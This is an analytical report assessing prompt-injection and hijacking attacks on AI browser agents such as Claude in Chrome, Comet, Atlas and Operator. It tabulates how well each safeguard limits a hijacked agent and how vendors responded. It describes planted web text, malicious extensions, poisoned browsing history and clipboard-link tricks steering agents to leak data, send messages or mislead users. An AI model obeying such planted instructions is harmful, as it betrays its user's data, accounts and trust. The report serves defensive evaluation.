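Researchers at the security firm Koi found a flaw in Claude's extension that let a malicious website send prompts straight to the assistant, without the user clicking anything. Anthropic patched it, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. Such a flaw could also undermine automatic review, because the reviewer would check each action against a request the attacker wrote.

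*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) describes how a malicious browser extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The attack is harder to arrange than a planted comment because the victim must have the extension installed. Malicious extensions were already dangerous before browsers had agents, but now they can also use the agent's abilities.

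### What each safeguard does against each harm

The table rates how well each safeguard limits an agent that an attacker has already hijacked. "Stops" means the harm can't happen while the safeguard is on. "Slows" means the safeguard works only if a person or a model decides correctly, or if the attacker doesn't find another route.

| Safeguard | Reading private data | Sending messages | Buying | Changing accounts | Misleading the user |
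|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | Stops, for accounts | Stops, from the user's accounts | Stops, with stored cards | Stops | Leaves open |
| Block on a site | Stops on that site | Stops on that site | Stops on that site | Slows | Leaves open |
| Question before entering a site | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Leaves open |
| Watch mode | Mostly leaves open | Slows | Slows | Slows | Leaves open |
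| Action confirmation | Mostly leaves open | Slows | Slows | Slows | Leaves open |
| Automatic review | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Mostly leaves open |
| Code that blocks the purchase button | Leaves open | Leaves open | Slows | Leaves open | Leaves open |

The high ratings for logged-out mode hold only while the agent stays signed out and the user keeps card numbers and addresses out of the chat. Site blocks are rated lower for account changes because passwords can be reset by email.

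Someone who wants an agent's help with email has to give up logged-out mode and site restrictions for the mailbox, and the remaining safeguards can only slow an attacker down. Suppose a reviewing model misses 17% of harmful messages, as Claude Code's did with harmful actions in Anthropic's real cases, and a user who sees every message approves half of the harmful ones. Then 8.5% of harmful messages go out if their mistakes are independent, and 17% if the user approves everything the model misses. Even 8.5% is worrying, because an attacker can write to the inbox every day.

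None of the safeguards offers much protection against an agent that misleads its user. Zenity planted false entries in the browsing history that agents consult, and reported that this could steer the agents towards recommendations chosen by the attacker. Fortune (2025) reported that, soon after Atlas launched, a user showed that a page could get the agent to copy a malicious link to the clipboard. The victim might paste the link after the agent has finished, when action confirmations and watch modes no longer apply.

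### Whether the results apply to today's products

Most published attacks targeted products that no longer exist or models that vendors have since replaced. Vendors' replies varied widely, even when researchers reported the same flaw to several of them.

| Published | Product and loss | Vendor's reply | Product in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Operator: private account details | The reported attack stopped working after about two weeks; OpenAI gave no details | Closed |
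| August 2025 | Comet: one-time login code | Partial fix | Available |
| August 2025 | Comet: card details at a fake shop | Perplexity later announced confirmations before purchases | Available |
| March 2026 | Comet: local files and a password vault | Block in code, which Zenity bypassed twice | Available |
| June 2026 | Atlas: login credentials | Fixed | Closed |
| June 2026 | Comet: login credentials | Closed the report without acting | Available |
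| June 2026 | Claude's extension: login credentials | Attempted a patch, which LayerX said failed | Available |
| August 2026 | Atlas: messages to contacts and an order | Acknowledged the risk; no patch | Closed |
| August 2026 | Claude in Chrome: mail, files and accounts | Classed the report as "informative" | Available |

Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* described the first Comet fix as partial. In LayerX's test, only OpenAI's fix reportedly held, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never answered. On the Gemini and Edge demonstrations, CTech reported only that some of the five vendors issued fixes while others argued that the behaviour was intended.

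Companies label a bug report "informative" when they don't think it requires a fix. Anthropic may reasonably see a successful injection as a known limitation of its model rather than a new flaw, but the distinction doesn't matter much to someone whose files an attacker has copied.

Nobody appears to have publicly repeated these attacks on the current versions. Zenity reported its Claude findings in December 2025 and January 2026, long before Anthropic made automatic review the default in the extension. Anthropic's own tests suggest its newer models are far harder to hijack. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the Claude and Atlas findings as unpatched in August, but the Claude attack may no longer work, because a model can become more resistant without a patch for any particular attack.

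Retesting would be cheap. Rehberger paid $200 for the one-month subscription he used to attack Operator, and Zenity presumably still has its test pages. But outsiders can't retest the data theft that Trail of Bits demonstrated, because it didn't name the products. No one has published a bypass of ChatGPT's cloud browser yet, though the product has existed only since July 2026.

Many of these demonstrations come from companies that gain when customers worry about AI agents. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the week it presented its attacks, and Brave makes a competing browser. The results can still be true, and vendors confirmed or fixed several of them, but this incentive affects which results the public hears about. A security firm has little reason to publish its failed attacks, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the ones it publishes. Rehberger was more forthcoming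 than most, writing that neither attacks nor defences work every time.

Academic tests support the same conclusion, and the researchers had fewer commercial motives. Wang and colleagues got both Atlas and Comet to leak private information from imitation sites. David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington concluded that "Browser agents aren't ready for the public" after his team's tests in early 2026. In those tests, browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Microsoft partly funded that research through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the safer ones. Zenity's demonstrations on Edge later that year suggest that a good result in one kind of test provides only limited reassurance.

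Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (July 2026) that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and she traced all four attacks to the same flaw. If she is right, improved versions of each separate safeguard may keep failing against new attacks. One layer can still hold when another fails, though. The purchase block in Atlas faced the same hijacked agent as the confirmation did, but it was not bypassed.

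### Attacks on real users

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal hijacking a browser agent to rob or impersonate its user. All the losses described here happened in demonstrations, mostly on accounts the researchers controlled.

The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* classifies Zenity's WhatsApp demonstration as an incident in which "the harm is realized", although the same entry calls the attack a proof of concept. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat its monitor's contents as its official view. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases could easily mistake a conference demonstration for a real attack.

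The lack of confirmed cases is evidence that attacks are still rare, and it fits with Google's scan of the public web, which found mostly experiments and pranks. It would be stronger evidence if victims could tell that their agent had been hijacked. A hijacked agent's actions look like the user's own to the bank, the shop and the mail provider. A person who finds a strange order on their account will probably suspect a stolen password and change it, without thinking of the product review their agent read the day before.

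Vendors can find such cases more easily because they can compare a complaint with the record of what the agent read and did. But no vendor, including OpenAI, appears to have published how many reports of unwanted purchases or messages it has investigated, or how many it traced to planted text.
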